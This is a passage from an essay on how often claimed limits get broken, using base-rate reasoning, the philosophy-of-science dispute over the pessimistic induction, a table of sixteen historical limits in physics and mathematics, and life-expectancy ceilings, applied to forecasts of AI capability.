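The base rate depends on which past cases are counted. Suppose a historian has found 100 claimed limits, 20 of which proved wrong. Scientists had derived 40 of the 100 from well-tested theories, and only two of those proved wrong. The other 60 were judgements by experts who could see no way forward, and 18 of those proved wrong. The historian can truthfully report a base rate of 5, 20 or 30 per cent. The table applies the same evidence to each base rate and includes the uncorrected list for comparison.

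| Past cases used | Share that fell | Chance of falling, given evidence 3 times likelier if the limit is real | Chance of falling, given evidence 3 times likelier if it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits derived from theory | 5% | 2% | 14% |
| All 100 limits | 20% | 8% | 43% |
| Expert judgements | 30% | 13% | 56% |
| Uncorrected list | 71% | 45% | 88% |

Moving from the first row to the third changes the answer about as much as learning something important about AI would. A mathematical proof that no computer can do a certain thing belongs with the limits derived from theory, and Marcus's claim that deep learning was hitting a wall belongs with the judgements. But one could also group his claim with predictions that a measured trend will stop, claims about computers, or statements by critics of an industry, and each group will have its own rate.

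Using only the cases most like the one in question makes the comparison more relevant, but it leaves fewer cases. Even two failures out of 40 give an unreliable rate, since one more would raise it by half. A class restricted to claims about the present kind of AI model would contain mostly undecided claims. A sensible compromise is to calculate the rate for several defensible classes and see whether they lead to the same plan. When they don't, the disagreement is about which class to use, and more anecdotes won't resolve it.

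### The same dispute in philosophy of science

Philosophers have been arguing about a selected list of failed scientific theories since 1981. Scientific realists hold that our best theories are at least approximately true, mainly because their success would otherwise be a miracle. In reply, *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (Laudan, 1981) listed twelve theories that were successful in their day but relied on things scientists no longer believe exist. The list includes the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the phlogiston theory of combustion and the caloric theory, which treated heat as a fluid.

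Laudan wrote that the list could go on "ad nauseam", and that for every successful past theory whose central terms still refer to something, one could find half a dozen whose terms do not. Many philosophers read this as the *pessimistic induction*, the argument that today's successful theories are probably false because most successful past theories were. It has the same form as the strong argument from broken limits, with "successful theory" in place of "limit claim".

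Laudan did not get the six-to-one ratio by counting, and he acknowledged that a proper test would require a much wider search of the historical record than he could do in a paper. He wrote that people who thought successful theories had generally been right about what exists had read only histories of the past theories most like our own. That was a fair complaint about survivorship bias, but his own list of twelve had the opposite bias because it included only theories unlike our own.

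Magnus and Callender's objection was about base rates, and it built on earlier work by Colin Howson and Peter Lewis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which only one theory in 50 is true, true theories always succeed, and false ones succeed 5 per cent of the time. Out of 1,000 theories, 20 are true and successful, and 49 are false and successful. Most successful theories are then false, as Laudan said, even though success raises the probability that a theory is true from 2 per cent to about 29. So Laudan's ratio may show only that true theories used to be rare.

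The same could be true of limits. If past experts announced a great many baseless limits, most of the limits they endorsed may have been broken even though their endorsement was useful evidence that a limit was real. Today's experts might be more careful than they were, or less careful.

Saatsi (2005), in *On the Pessimistic Induction and Two Fallacies*, defended Laudan by interpreting him as wanting only to break the link between success and truth, not to forecast which current theories scientists will abandon. This interpretation protects Laudan's argument from some of its critics but makes it useless for prediction. The weak and strong forms of the argument from broken limits differ in the same way.

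Saatsi also discusses a trap that the philosopher Marc Lange described. You join a company's board of ten and learn that its membership has changed 240 times in ten years. All 240 changes may have involved the seat you have just taken, while the other nine directors stayed throughout, so the count doesn't show that most of the board will soon be gone. A list of broken limits can mislead in the same way. If forecasters name a new maximum for some quantity every year and are wrong every year, the list gains an entry each time, even if no other limit has been broken. Lange's remedy was to ask what share of the theories accepted at a given moment were false. For limits, that means choosing a date, collecting the claims that stood on that date, and following all of them forward.

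### Drawing the examples at random

The most direct way to check a hand-picked list is to draw a random sample. Mizrahi (2013), in *The pessimistic induction*, searched three Oxford science dictionaries and a companion to the history of science for the word "theory", numbered the 124 instances, and used a random number generator to choose 40. Scientists still accepted 29 of these theories, had abandoned six (15 per cent), and were debating the other five. Even if all five debated theories turn out to be false, the share of rejected theories would be about 27 per cent, far below Laudan's six out of seven.

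In the blog post *A few thoughts on Moti Mizrahi's "The Pessimistic Induction"* (2015), a philosopher welcomed Mizrahi's attempt to collect data but found several faults with it. Dictionaries of present-day science are much less likely to include discarded theories. Recent theories have also had less time to run into contrary evidence. And if successful theories fail 15 or 27 per cent of the time, it is odd to call a false theory's success a miracle.

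The complaint about dictionaries seems to me the most damaging, and the retelling formula shows why. Suppose that a modern reference work is ten times as likely to include an accepted theory as an abandoned one. Leaving aside the debated theories, Mizrahi's sample has six abandoned theories for every 29 accepted ones. Correcting for the bias changes the ratio to 60 to 29, which reverses the conclusion, since about two-thirds of all theories would have been abandoned. The factor of ten is a guess, but nothing in the sample rules it out. Drawing at random from a biased list reproduces the bias, so nearly all the limits in a random sample would hold if the sample came from a physics textbook, and nearly all would have been broken if it came from a book of famous wrong predictions.

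Another philosopher, K. Brad Wray, called the samples preliminary, and Mizrahi responded in *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories* with a larger search, which found 1,046 entries that mentioned a theory, an entity or a posit (something a theory assumes to exist). In a random sample of 40, scientists accepted 32, had abandoned three and were debating five. Mizrahi pointed out that the dictionaries have entries on phlogiston and caloric, and that the companion covers science from the Renaissance onwards. This shows that abandoned theories have some chance of inclusion, but they may still be much less likely to be included than accepted ones.

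Another test in the same paper is weaker. Mizrahi took 50 search results from life-science articles, found 32 things that biologists currently believe in, and compared these with the twelve items on Laudan's list. Laudan never offered those twelve as a complete count, so the comparison can't be used to estimate proportions.

Both old and recent cases can mislead. Ludwig Fahrbach, whom Mizrahi cites, calculated that scientists had abandoned every theory on Laudan's list more than a hundred years ago, during the first 5 per cent of all scientific work ever done. The failure of phlogiston may be a poor guide to theories that have survived modern experiments. But a sample full of recent theories will understate the failure rate, because some of them will fail but haven't yet. Recent limit claims have the same problem, and correcting for it requires knowing how long limits usually last.

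Even a perfect random sample of past theories would not be enough to judge today's. Magnus and Callender compare the problem to pouring half the balls from one urn into another and drawing only from the second. The draws are evidence about the first urn only if both urns hold the same mixture. Realists and their opponents disagree about whether today's theories are like past ones in this way.

### Who has to show that a new case is different

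Realists have often replied by narrowing the reference class. Devitt's *The 'No Miracles Argument' Does Not Commit The Base Rate Fallacy* (2019) argues that the base-rate objection considers the wrong group of theories, since realists defend only well-established theories, not all current ones. This is legitimate if one can tell which theories are well established before knowing how they fare. Laudan had already criticized some realists for limiting their claim to "mature" sciences and then defining a mature science as one whose new theories preserve the old ones, which made counterexamples impossible. Defenders of AI ceilings would be doing the same if they dismissed every broken limit as improperly derived, as would their opponents if they explained away every unbroken limit by saying that the right inventor hadn't come along yet.

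It is also unclear what to count. Saatsi saw no principled way to list all the theories that were both false and unsuccessful. The list could include only proposals by eminent scientists or everything in the journals, and the rates would depend on that choice. Similarly, someone counting claims about limits has to decide whether fifty scientists who said that people would never fly made fifty claims or one.

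*How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory* (Nyström, 2025) defends a practical approach proposed by Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann. Their approach takes the success rate within a single research field and treats the next theory as a random draw from that field. The philosopher Florian Boge had objected with an analogy. Even if some weather forecasters in ancient Greece were fairly successful, it doesn't follow that a new forecaster will be successful just because she also talks about the weather, since her methods might be entirely different.

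Nyström replies that they might differ, but that whoever says so has to identify the difference and show that it affects the chance of success. The difference could also be in her favour. Until someone does this, the field's record is the best estimate available, and later results will correct it if it is wrong. This seems right for AI ceilings too. AI may be unlike any earlier technology, but that alone doesn't show whether its ceilings are more or less likely to fall. Nyström's rule helps less with choosing which field's record to use, and physics gives a different starting estimate than computing.

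It is easier to see that a limit has been broken than that a theory is true. Magnus and Callender point out that doctors can check a test for a disease because the disease eventually produces symptoms, whereas nothing beyond continued success shows that a theory is true. Broken limits can be checked too, since anyone who watched the Wrights fly could see that Newcomb had been wrong. People can therefore count how many limits have been broken without settling a philosophical dispute, although they can't tell which of the others will hold forever.

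*The No-Miracles Argument Does Not Commit the Base-Rate Neglect Fallacy* (2022), a philosophy conference abstract, argues that people can't be guilty of neglecting a base rate that nobody has. Even if that's right, the base rate is still unknown. Magnus and Callender advised looking at particular cases instead of arguing about all theories at once. Physicists, for example, came to believe in atoms because of specific experiments, not by arguing that most theories about atoms turn out to be true. Magnus and Callender did allow statistical arguments where independent evidence can fix the base rate. On their advice, the reasons for a particular AI ceiling deserve most of the attention, and the record of past limits is worth using where somebody has been able to count it.

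### Belief and preparation

It can be reasonable to believe in a ceiling and still prepare for its failure. A person who tests positive for the rare disease probably doesn't have it, but Magnus and Callender note that it may still be wise to quarantine everyone who tests positive. This would inconvenience 50 healthy people for each sick one, but it would contain the disease and be far better than quarantining all 1,000. The authorities would be acting on a 2 per cent chance that each person is ill, without believing that any particular person is. Rabi made the same point in his reply to Fermi about the ten per cent.

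In the simplest case, preparation is worth its cost if the chance that the ceiling fails, multiplied by the loss that preparation would prevent, exceeds that cost. If the chance is 8 per cent, the preventable loss must be more than 12.5 times the cost, compared with about 2.3 times if the chance is 43 per cent. A government that is fairly sure AI will not reach some dangerous ability could therefore still have good reason to pay for safeguards, without contradicting the experts who predict the ceiling.

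The probability still matters. If the possible loss is large enough, this rule can justify almost any expense on almost any fear, and an estimate of one in a million is usually too uncertain to justify large spending. It is often better to start with cheap measures. In the disease example, doctors could give a more accurate but more expensive test to only the 51 people who tested positive, instead of all 1,000. For AI, this would mean monitoring how close systems are getting to the ceiling and delaying expensive preparations until they get near it. That plan depends on a warning arriving in time. Yudkowsky, as Aird quotes him, predicts that there will be no unmistakable sign of artificial general intelligence before it is running. If he is right, some of the expensive preparations have to be made early.

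The same 8 per cent chance can justify buying insurance without justifying a bet. A company that borrows heavily to build something that will pay off only if AI passes the ceiling loses its money in the other 92 per cent of cases. It would need an enormous payoff to make up for that, and its lenders should not treat a list of famous broken limits as evidence of better odds.

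## Limits that fell and limits that held in the history of science

No count of all limit claims is available, so the table below compares sixteen examples, including limits that held and limits that fell. These well-documented cases were chosen to show different outcomes, so the share of broken limits among them is not a base rate. Another choice of sixteen could produce almost any share.

"Basis" means the main reason people had at the time. "Missing imagination" means the claimant couldn't think of a way to do something and concluded that there was none. For limits that held, the years run to December 2026.

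| Date | Claim | Basis | Outcome | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1775 | No machine can run for ever without a source of energy | Experience, later a physical law | Held | 251 so far |
| 1775 | Nobody can square the circle with straightedge and compass | Failed attempts | Held, proved in 1882 | 107 to the proof |
| 1824 | No heat engine can beat a reversible one working between the same temperatures | Physical law | Held | 202 so far |
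| 1835 | Nobody can ever learn what the stars are made of | Missing imagination | Refuted in 1859 | 24 |
| 1873 | A light microscope cannot separate details much closer than half a wavelength | Physical law | Circumvented in 1999 | 126 |
| 1903 | No practicable aeroplane can carry people far using known materials and forces | Engineering judgement | Refuted in 1905 | 2 |
| 1905 | No signal can travel faster than light | Physical law | Held | 121 so far |
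| 1920 | A wind turbine can capture at most 59.3% of the wind's energy | Physical law | Held | 106 so far |
| 1936 | Round, static electron lenses always blur the image | Proof | Circumvented in 1998 | 62 |
| 1946 | Among *n* points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows barely faster than *n* | Conjecture | Refuted in 2026 | 80 |
| 1948 | No code can send data reliably above a channel's capacity | Proof | Held | 78 so far |
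| 1961 | A solar cell with one junction can convert at most about 30% of sunlight | Physical law | Circumvented in 1997 | 36 |
| 1968 | No superconductor will work above roughly 40 K | Estimate from theory | Refuted in 1987 | 19 |
| 1999 | The time needed to solve the logic problem 3-SAT must grow exponentially | Conjecture | Refuted in 2026 | 27 |
| 2002 | Certain constraint problems are hard even to solve very roughly (unique games) | Conjecture | Held, proved in 2026 | 24 to the proof |
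| 2026 | No method can multiply matrices with an exponent below 9/4 | Proof | Held | Under 1 |

None of the claims that rested on a proof or a physical law turned out false. A correct proof cannot have a false conclusion, and for physical laws the result partly reflects which rows the table includes. But people got around three of these limits, so a sound limit can still be a poor guide to what people will achieve.

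### Squaring the circle

Squaring a circle means constructing a square of exactly the same area, using only a straightedge and compass and a finite number of steps. Greek geometers were already trying in the fifth century BC. By the eighteenth century, amateurs were sending the Paris Academy of Sciences so many solutions that in 1775 it resolved to stop reading them, along with submissions on doubling the cube, trisecting the angle and perpetual motion machines. The Academy explained that in more than seventy years it had found no sender who understood the difficulties, and that the search for perpetual motion had ruined more than one family.

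The Academy had no proof. In the 1760s Johann Lambert had shown that π is irrational, meaning that no fraction of whole numbers equals it. This did not settle the question, because √2 is also irrational and can be constructed as the diagonal of a square with sides of length 1. The Academy was relying on a long run of failed attempts, many by people who were not good mathematicians. Abbe's limit had similar support in 1990.

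The proof took another 107 years. Every step with straightedge and compass amounts to solving a linear or quadratic equation, so any length constructed from a unit length is *algebraic*, meaning it solves some polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. A circle of radius 1 has area π, so a square of equal area needs a side of √π, and if √π were algebraic, π would be too. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that raising *e* to a non-zero algebraic power never gives an algebraic number. But *e*^(iπ) = −1, which is algebraic, so iπ cannot be algebraic, and neither can π.

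That proof rules out every method that uses only a straightedge and compass, including methods nobody has thought of. It doesn't rule out methods that use other tools, and Archimedes had already squared the circle using a spiral. Amateurs kept trying anyway. In 1897 the Indiana House of Representatives voted 67 to 0 for a bill based on a supposed solution, and the state Senate shelved it after a visiting mathematician spoke to the senators.

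### Shannon's capacity and the lower ceiling beneath it

In 1948 Claude Shannon of Bell Labs proved that every noisy communication channel has a *capacity*, a rate above which nobody can send data reliably. For a channel with bandwidth *B*, signal power *S* and ordinary random noise of power *N*, it is

*C* = *B* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*)

A telephone line that carries 3,100 hertz of speech, with a signal 3,000 times as strong as the noise, has a capacity of about 36,000 bits per second. Shannon proved that below this rate, some codes can make errors arbitrarily rare. His proof averaged over codes picked at random, which engineers could not use in practice because long random codes take far too long to decode.

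Engineers spent the next 45 years trying to get near the limit. Many came to treat a lower figure, the *cutoff rate*, as the practical maximum, because above it a leading decoding method became unmanageably slow. At a workshop in Florida in 1971, some of them wondered whether coding theory was dead. In 1993 Claude Berrou and Alain Glavieux presented turbo codes, which needed only about 17 per cent more signal power than Shannon's theoretical minimum. Many specialists assumed that they had made a mistake, until others reproduced the results. By 2001 another family of codes needed only about 1 per cent more than the minimum in simulations. Robert Gallager had invented that family around 1960, but almost everyone had forgotten it.

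Nobody has passed Shannon's limit, so an engineer who predicted in 1980 that no code ever would is still right. A colleague who predicted that no practical code would beat the cutoff rate would have been proved wrong by 1993. Both could have cited correct calculations, but the colleague's applied to only one way of decoding.

The limit that held constrained telephone users less than it had seemed to. Modems reached 33,600 bits per second in the mid-1990s, close to the capacity calculated above. Home connections then became hundreds of times faster because engineers started using frequencies far above speech on the same copper wires, and later switched to glass fibre. Shannon's theorem also applies to those channels, but they have much more bandwidth.

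### Limits from physics

Sadi Carnot's limit on heat engines follows from the impossibility of perpetual motion. Carnot imagined a reversible engine, which can also run backwards and use work to pump heat from cold to hot. If another engine got more work out of the same heat, it could drive the reversible engine backwards to return all that heat to the hot side and still have work left over, so the two together would be a perpetual motion machine. In modern terms, an engine can turn at most 1 − *T*(cold)/*T*(hot) of its heat into work, with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. A gas turbine burning fuel at 1,600 °C on a 15 °C day could in principle reach 85 per cent. After two centuries of effort, the best gas-fired power stations reach about 64 per cent.

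Carnot believed that heat was caloric, the fluid on Laudan's list of abandoned theories. Physicists gave up caloric a few decades later but kept Carnot's limit, because Rudolf Clausius repaired the argument for it in 1850. So a limit can remain valid after scientists abandon the theory behind it. And since Carnot derived his limit from the impossibility of perpetual motion, the table arguably lists one fact twice.

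Albert Betz's limit for wind turbines exists because air must keep moving after it passes the rotor. A rotor that stopped the air completely would block the air coming behind it and capture no energy. If the wind has lost a fraction *a* of its speed when it reaches the rotor, the rotor captures 4*a*(1 − *a*)² of the energy that would otherwise have crossed its area. This share peaks at 16/27, or 59.3 per cent, when *a* = 1/3. Large modern turbines capture a little under 50 per cent.

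The best-known recent challenge to the light-speed limit lasted about six months. In 2011 physicists on the OPERA experiment in Italy reported that neutrinos from CERN, 730 kilometres away, were arriving about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. They later found that a badly connected fibre-optic cable had distorted their timing.

### How the others fell

The French philosopher Auguste Comte wrote in 1835 that astronomers might determine the shapes, distances, sizes and motions of the stars but could never by any means study their chemical composition. He assumed that chemical analysis requires a sample. Joseph von Fraunhofer had mapped hundreds of dark lines in the Sun's spectrum two decades earlier, and in 1859 Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen worked out that each element produces its own set of lines. Kirchhoff recognized sodium in the Sun, and within five years astronomers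 were identifying elements in other stars. This refuted Comte because he had ruled out every method of study. If he had said only that nobody would ever obtain a piece of a star, his claim would have stood until 2004, when the Genesis probe brought back particles from the Sun.

The temperature ceiling on superconductors, which carry current without resistance when cold enough, had a much better basis. In the accepted theory, vibrations of the crystal bind electrons into pairs. In 1968 William McMillan used this theory to estimate the highest temperature at which known families of materials could superconduct, and his highest estimate was about 40 kelvin (−233 °C). The experimental record seemed to support him, since it reached 23 kelvin in 1973 and stayed there for 13 years. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller found signs of superconductivity near 35 kelvin in a ceramic, and early in 1987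 other researchers reached 93 kelvin in a related ceramic.

Most physicists think that something other than vibrations binds the electrons in these ceramics, so a defender of the ceiling could say that they only circumvented it. But Philip Allen and Robert Dynes had shown in 1975 that the ceiling itself was unsound, because McMillan had used his formula outside the range where it was accurate. In 2015 a team in Mainz reached 203 kelvin in hydrogen sulphide under enormous pressure, and vibrations apparently do bind the electrons in that material.

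In mathematics, too, a conjectured limit can fall while a proved one stands. Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that *n* points in a plane can have at most about *n* pairs exactly one unit apart, multiplied by a factor that grows more slowly than any power of *n*. An OpenAI model refuted this in 2026, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* (2026). Its construction beat the conjectured exponent of 1 by only about 10⁻³⁸, and the mathematician Will Sawin soon raised the exponent to about 1.014. Mathematicians have also proved that the exponent cannot exceed 4/3, and that bound still stands.

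Otto Scherzer's limit on electron microscopes was based on a proof from the start. A lens that bends rays too strongly at its edge blurs the image, and makers of glass optics cancel this error by adding a lens with the opposite error. Scherzer showed in 1936 that electron microscopes cannot be corrected this way if their lenses are round, their fields do not change with time, and there is no electric charge in the beam's path. Under those conditions the error always has the same sign, so no combination of lenses cancels it.

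In 1947 Scherzer listed ways around his theorem, each of which dropped one of its assumptions. Lenses that were not round looked promising, but they needed many magnets in almost perfect alignment, and decades of attempts failed to improve on the best ordinary microscopes. Dennis Gabor invented holography while looking for another solution. In 1998, 62 years after the theorem and 51 years after Scherzer's list, a German team that included Maximilian Haider, Harald Rose and Knut Urban used six-pole magnets to sharpen a microscope's resolution from 0.24 to 0.14 nanometres.

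The *Shockley-Queisser limit* applies to solar cells with one junction, meaning a single light-absorbing layer that separates charge. The layer cannot use photons below a threshold energy, and it loses the excess energy of photons above the threshold as heat. A lower threshold therefore captures more photons but loses more of their energy as heat. In 1961, William Shockley and Hans Queisser calculated that a cell with the best threshold could convert only about 30 per cent of the energy in sunlight into electricity. A more realistic solar spectrum raises the figure to 33.7 per cent.

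Single-junction cells have stayed below Shockley and Queisser's limit. Stacking layers, with the highest energy threshold on top, gets past it by letting each layer absorb the photons it converts most efficiently. A Japanese team passed 30 per cent with two layers in 1997, and by 2020 an American six-layer cell had passed 47 per cent under concentrated light. Shockley and Queisser were right about the device they analysed, but anyone who took their figure as a limit on solar power in general was proved wrong after 36 years. Stacking has its own limit of about 68 per cent in ordinary sunlight, even with infinitely many layers.

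### What counts as broken

Of the sixteen claims, eight held, five were false, and people circumvented three. The share of limits that broke depends on how one counts those three.

| Treatment of the three circumvented limits | Broken limits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as broken | 8 of 16 | 50% |
| Count them as held | 5 of 16 | 31% |
| Leave them out | 5 of 13 | 38% |

Reporting the three outcomes separately gives 31 per cent refuted, 19 per cent circumvented and 50 per cent held, and loses the least information. A single judgement can also change the figures. Accepting the defence of the superconductor ceiling would reduce the refuted claims from five to four, and their share from 31 to 25 per cent. These differences come from definitions alone and would arise even if people remembered every limit.

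The 1999 claim about 3-SAT is the hardest to classify. The problem is to find true-or-false values for *n* variables that satisfy a long list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts. According to *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026), Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis in 1999. It holds that no algorithm can do fundamentally better, because the time must grow at least as fast as 2 to the power *cn*, for some fixed *c* above zero. The hypothesis is an assumption in many other results about what computers cannot do quickly.

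OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) gives an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of *n*. A Claude research model found the algorithm's core without human input. However, Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm does nothing cleverer than trying every combination unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

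The hypothesis is therefore false, but its refutation doesn't let anyone solve a real 3-SAT problem faster. The solar cell is the opposite case, since the claim is true and people got the electricity anyway. If "broken" means that people obtained what the limit seemed to rule out, the three circumvented limits count and this one doesn't, so 7 of the 16 limits (44 per cent) were broken.

### One blocked route

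Scherzer's theorem and the Shockley-Queisser limit each closed one route to a goal. People often wrongly conclude from such results that nobody will reach the goal. Gwern Branwen's essay *Technology Forecasting* treats this as a standard mistake of pessimists. A technology needs only one way to work, so a forecast of failure is right only if every way fails. Someone who told the Wright brothers that their methods would never produce birdlike flight would have been correct, but the brothers did not need to fly like birds.

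If five independent routes each have a 20 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent. A critic who proves that one of them is impossible does valuable work but lowers this only to 59 per cent.

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that the routes are independent. People have designed perpetual motion machines with unbalanced wheels, magnets, floats and sponges, and every design failed for the same reason. Counting each design as an independent route would have made success look almost certain. Branwen's main examples, the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme and Edison's light bulb, are also all successes, so they have the same defect as the stories about Rutherford and the Wrights.

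Branwen does allow two cases in which a single obstacle is enough to block a goal. One is a universal proof, such as one from thermodynamics or information theory, that rules out the goal itself. The other is a bottleneck that every known route must pass through. For example, breeding human embryos over many generations in a laboratory would require turning stem cells into eggs and sperm, and there may be only one good way to do that, whereas there are many ways to synthesize a genome from scratch.

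Some people make this error about AI when they argue that problems such as 3-SAT are intractable for any computer, so no AI can be much more capable than a human. Branwen accepts the theorems but rejects the conclusion, because the theorems concern exact answers in the worst case. An AI could gain a large advantage from good approximations on ordinary cases, or just from being somewhat better than its competitors. Similarly, even if current models are a dead end, it doesn't follow that AI in general is limited, unless every design shares the same obstacle.

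### Limits that researchers proved in 2026

Matrix multiplication is an unusually clear example of the difference between a limit on one method and a limit on the goal itself. Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers in the obvious way takes about *n*³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs about *n*^2.81. The smallest exponent that any method can approach is called ω. It cannot be below 2, because the answer has *n*² entries, and by 2024 researchers had lowered the best known upper bound on it to about 2.371.

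Researchers had lowered the upper bound on ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, mainly by refining one approach, the laser method, and they knew it was nearing its limit. In 2015 Andris Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and François Le Gall proved that a broad version of the method, applied to the usual starting point, could never give a bound below about 2.308. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) described a new record as also marking the end of the line for the method. Anyone who had taken these results as a limit on matrix multiplication itself would have been proved wrong in October 2026, when OpenAI used polynomial multiplication instead to prove that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) soon reached the same bound with an explicit construction.

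The new route also had a limit. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) proved that no combination of the route's ingredients can bring the exponent below 9/4. The paper described this as a barrier that a better method would have to get around. Many researchers thought the true exponent was 2, and given the history, it would have been natural to expect somebody to find such a method.

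On 24 November OpenAI proved that ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, is exactly 9/4. Maier (2026) outlines the argument in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. If some algorithm beat 9/4 by a fixed margin, one could use it repeatedly to compress a certain kind of network that checks whether all the words in a list are different. This would eventually shrink the network below the minimum size set by a separate theorem. The result covers every algorithm built from ordinary arithmetic. To multiply two 10,000-by-10,000 matrices, for example, any such algorithm needs at least 500 million multiplications or divisions, five times the number of entries in the answer.

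Aaronson recalls in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that colleagues had often told him with extreme confidence that the exponent was 2. He doubted it only because he saw no strong argument either way. Their mistake was the opposite of Newcomb's, since they predicted that a barrier would fall completely, and it fell only part of the way and stopped for good. Lists of famous wrong predictions seldom include mistakes of this kind.

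The Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, followed a similar course within two months. The standard fast method takes about *n* log *n* steps, and nobody had beaten that since the 1960s. OpenAI's models beat it very slightly in October. In November they found a method that needs about *n* times the square root of log *n* steps, in a model of computation that counts simple linear operations, and proved that no method in that model can do substantially better. The problem would therefore appear on both a list of broken limits, for the October result, and a list of limits that held, for the November proof.

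The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, was a claimed limit that many specialists doubted. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) describes it roughly as the claim that a problem about satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard even to approximate poorly. OpenAI published a proof on 6 October. Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) explains that, for a whole range of optimization problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation method is therefore NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. One of these problems is to divide a network into two parts with as many links as possible between them. Since the 1990s computer scientists have had a fast method that always gets at least 87.8 per cent of the best possible number. The search for a better guarantee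 now looks hopeless, unless every NP-hard problem has a fast solution.

That last possibility is the P versus NP question, which is still open. The closest result to an answer came on 23 November, when Anthropic's and OpenAI's AI models each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic version of the claim that P and NP differ. Theorists had known since the 1990s that a broad class of arguments, called natural proofs, probably could not establish limits of this type. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, thinks the new proofs avoid this obstacle through diagonalization, one of the oldest techniques in the field. He had lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 per cent when the Exponential Time Hypothesis fell, and he raised it to 96 after the new proofs.

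## Fields where the claims can be counted

To estimate how often predicted limits are broken, a researcher can collect the limit claims that experts published in one field and check each against later measurements. This works best when the claims are dated and concern a quantity measured every year. Fame then matters much less, because forgotten claims can still be found in the published record, so ceilings that held should be about as likely to be counted as ceilings that fell. The researcher may still search carelessly or score claims unfairly, but others can repeat the work and find the mistake.

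### Ceilings on life expectancy

Life expectancy at birth is the average age at which newborns would die if the current year's death rates never changed. Demographers have published ceilings on it for about a century. Oeppen and Vaupel (2002), in *Broken limits to life expectancy*, compared those ceilings with the record, meaning women's life expectancy in the country where it was highest at the time. The record had risen by about three months per year for 160 years, from 46 in Sweden in 1840 to almost 85 in Japan.

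According to TIME, the record human life span had passed a dozen proposed ceilings, most of them within ten years of publication. *The maximum human life span will likely increase this century* (Pearce and Raftery, 2021) gives an average of five years for the record to pass ceilings proposed between 1928 and 1990.

The earliest of these limits on life expectancy came from Louis Dublin, an American insurance statistician. In 1928 he estimated the lowest death rate that seemed achievable at each age and calculated a maximum life expectancy of 64.75 years. Americans could then expect to live about 57 years. He had no figures for New Zealand, where women had already passed 64.75 in 1921. In 1936 Dublin and Alfred Lotka raised the limit to 69.93, which women in Iceland passed in 1941.

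Counting these failures makes them look more independent than they are. A later version of Oeppen and Vaupel's article, in the Swedish Social Insurance Agency's *Perspectives on Mortality Forecasting* (2006), cites 17 works for the view it attacks, but they come from only nine authors, teams or institutions, and five are editions of the same United Nations report. Some people kept revising the same estimate. According to Waldron's *Literature Review of Long-Term Mortality Projections* (2005), James Fries put the maximum average lifespan at 85 in 1980 and at 87.8 in 2003. *Compression of Morbidity 1980–2011* raises it to 90. Similarly, one seat can account for most of the changes on Lange's company board.

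The count of broken ceilings also depends on how the claims are scored. Oeppen and Vaupel tested every ceiling against the longest-lived women in the world, but several of the claims were about men and women together or a single country.

| Claim | Population it concerned | When the record for women passed it | When that population passed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dublin, 1928: 64.75 years | Americans | 1921 | Early 1940s |
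| US Census Bureau demographers, 1947: 72.1 years at most by 2000 | White American-born men | By 1950 | About 1987, for all white American men |
| S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues, 1990: 85 years | Both sexes together | 2002 | No large country so far |
| Japan's official forecast, 1997: 82.95 years in 2050 | Japan, both sexes | Before publication | By 2019 |

Oeppen and Vaupel's test is fair for a ceiling that is supposed to be biological, because a single human population above it refutes it. The 1947 demographers did write of a "biological minimum of mortality". But a pension official planning for American men could have relied on their figure for about forty years. The Japanese forecast was bad on either test, since the country reached in about two decades the level officials had expected after five decades.

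The five-year average also shows how close the ceilings were to the existing record. The record rises by three months per year, so a ceiling broken after five years stood only about 15 months above the record when it was published. It seemed much further away to the experts because they were looking at their own countries. These ceilings are therefore a poor comparison for one set far above the record.

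Oeppen and Vaupel were also trying to discredit official forecasts, so they had no particular reason to look for ceilings that had held. They called the record of these limits "ludicrous" and blamed it for letting politicians postpone pension reform. Their complaint was justified, since a review of forecasts from 13 European Union countries in the 1990s found that all 13 assumed progress would slow and ten set a final limit.

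### How straight the line was

Olshansky and others had argued that past gains in life expectancy came mainly from saving infants and children, which a population can do only once. Oeppen and Vaupel replied that record life expectancy had kept rising after 1950 because old people were living longer. A Japanese woman of 65 could expect to live 13 more years in 1950 and 22 more by the early 2000s. They argued that the rise should be slowing if a ceiling were near, and that it was not.

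They suggested that steady percentage cuts in death rates make life expectancy rise in a straight line. In adults, the risk of dying grows by roughly 10 per cent with each year of age. If medicine and better living conditions cut the risk at every age by 2 per cent a year, the age at which people reach a given level of risk rises by about a fifth of a year annually, and life expectancy rises by about two years per decade.

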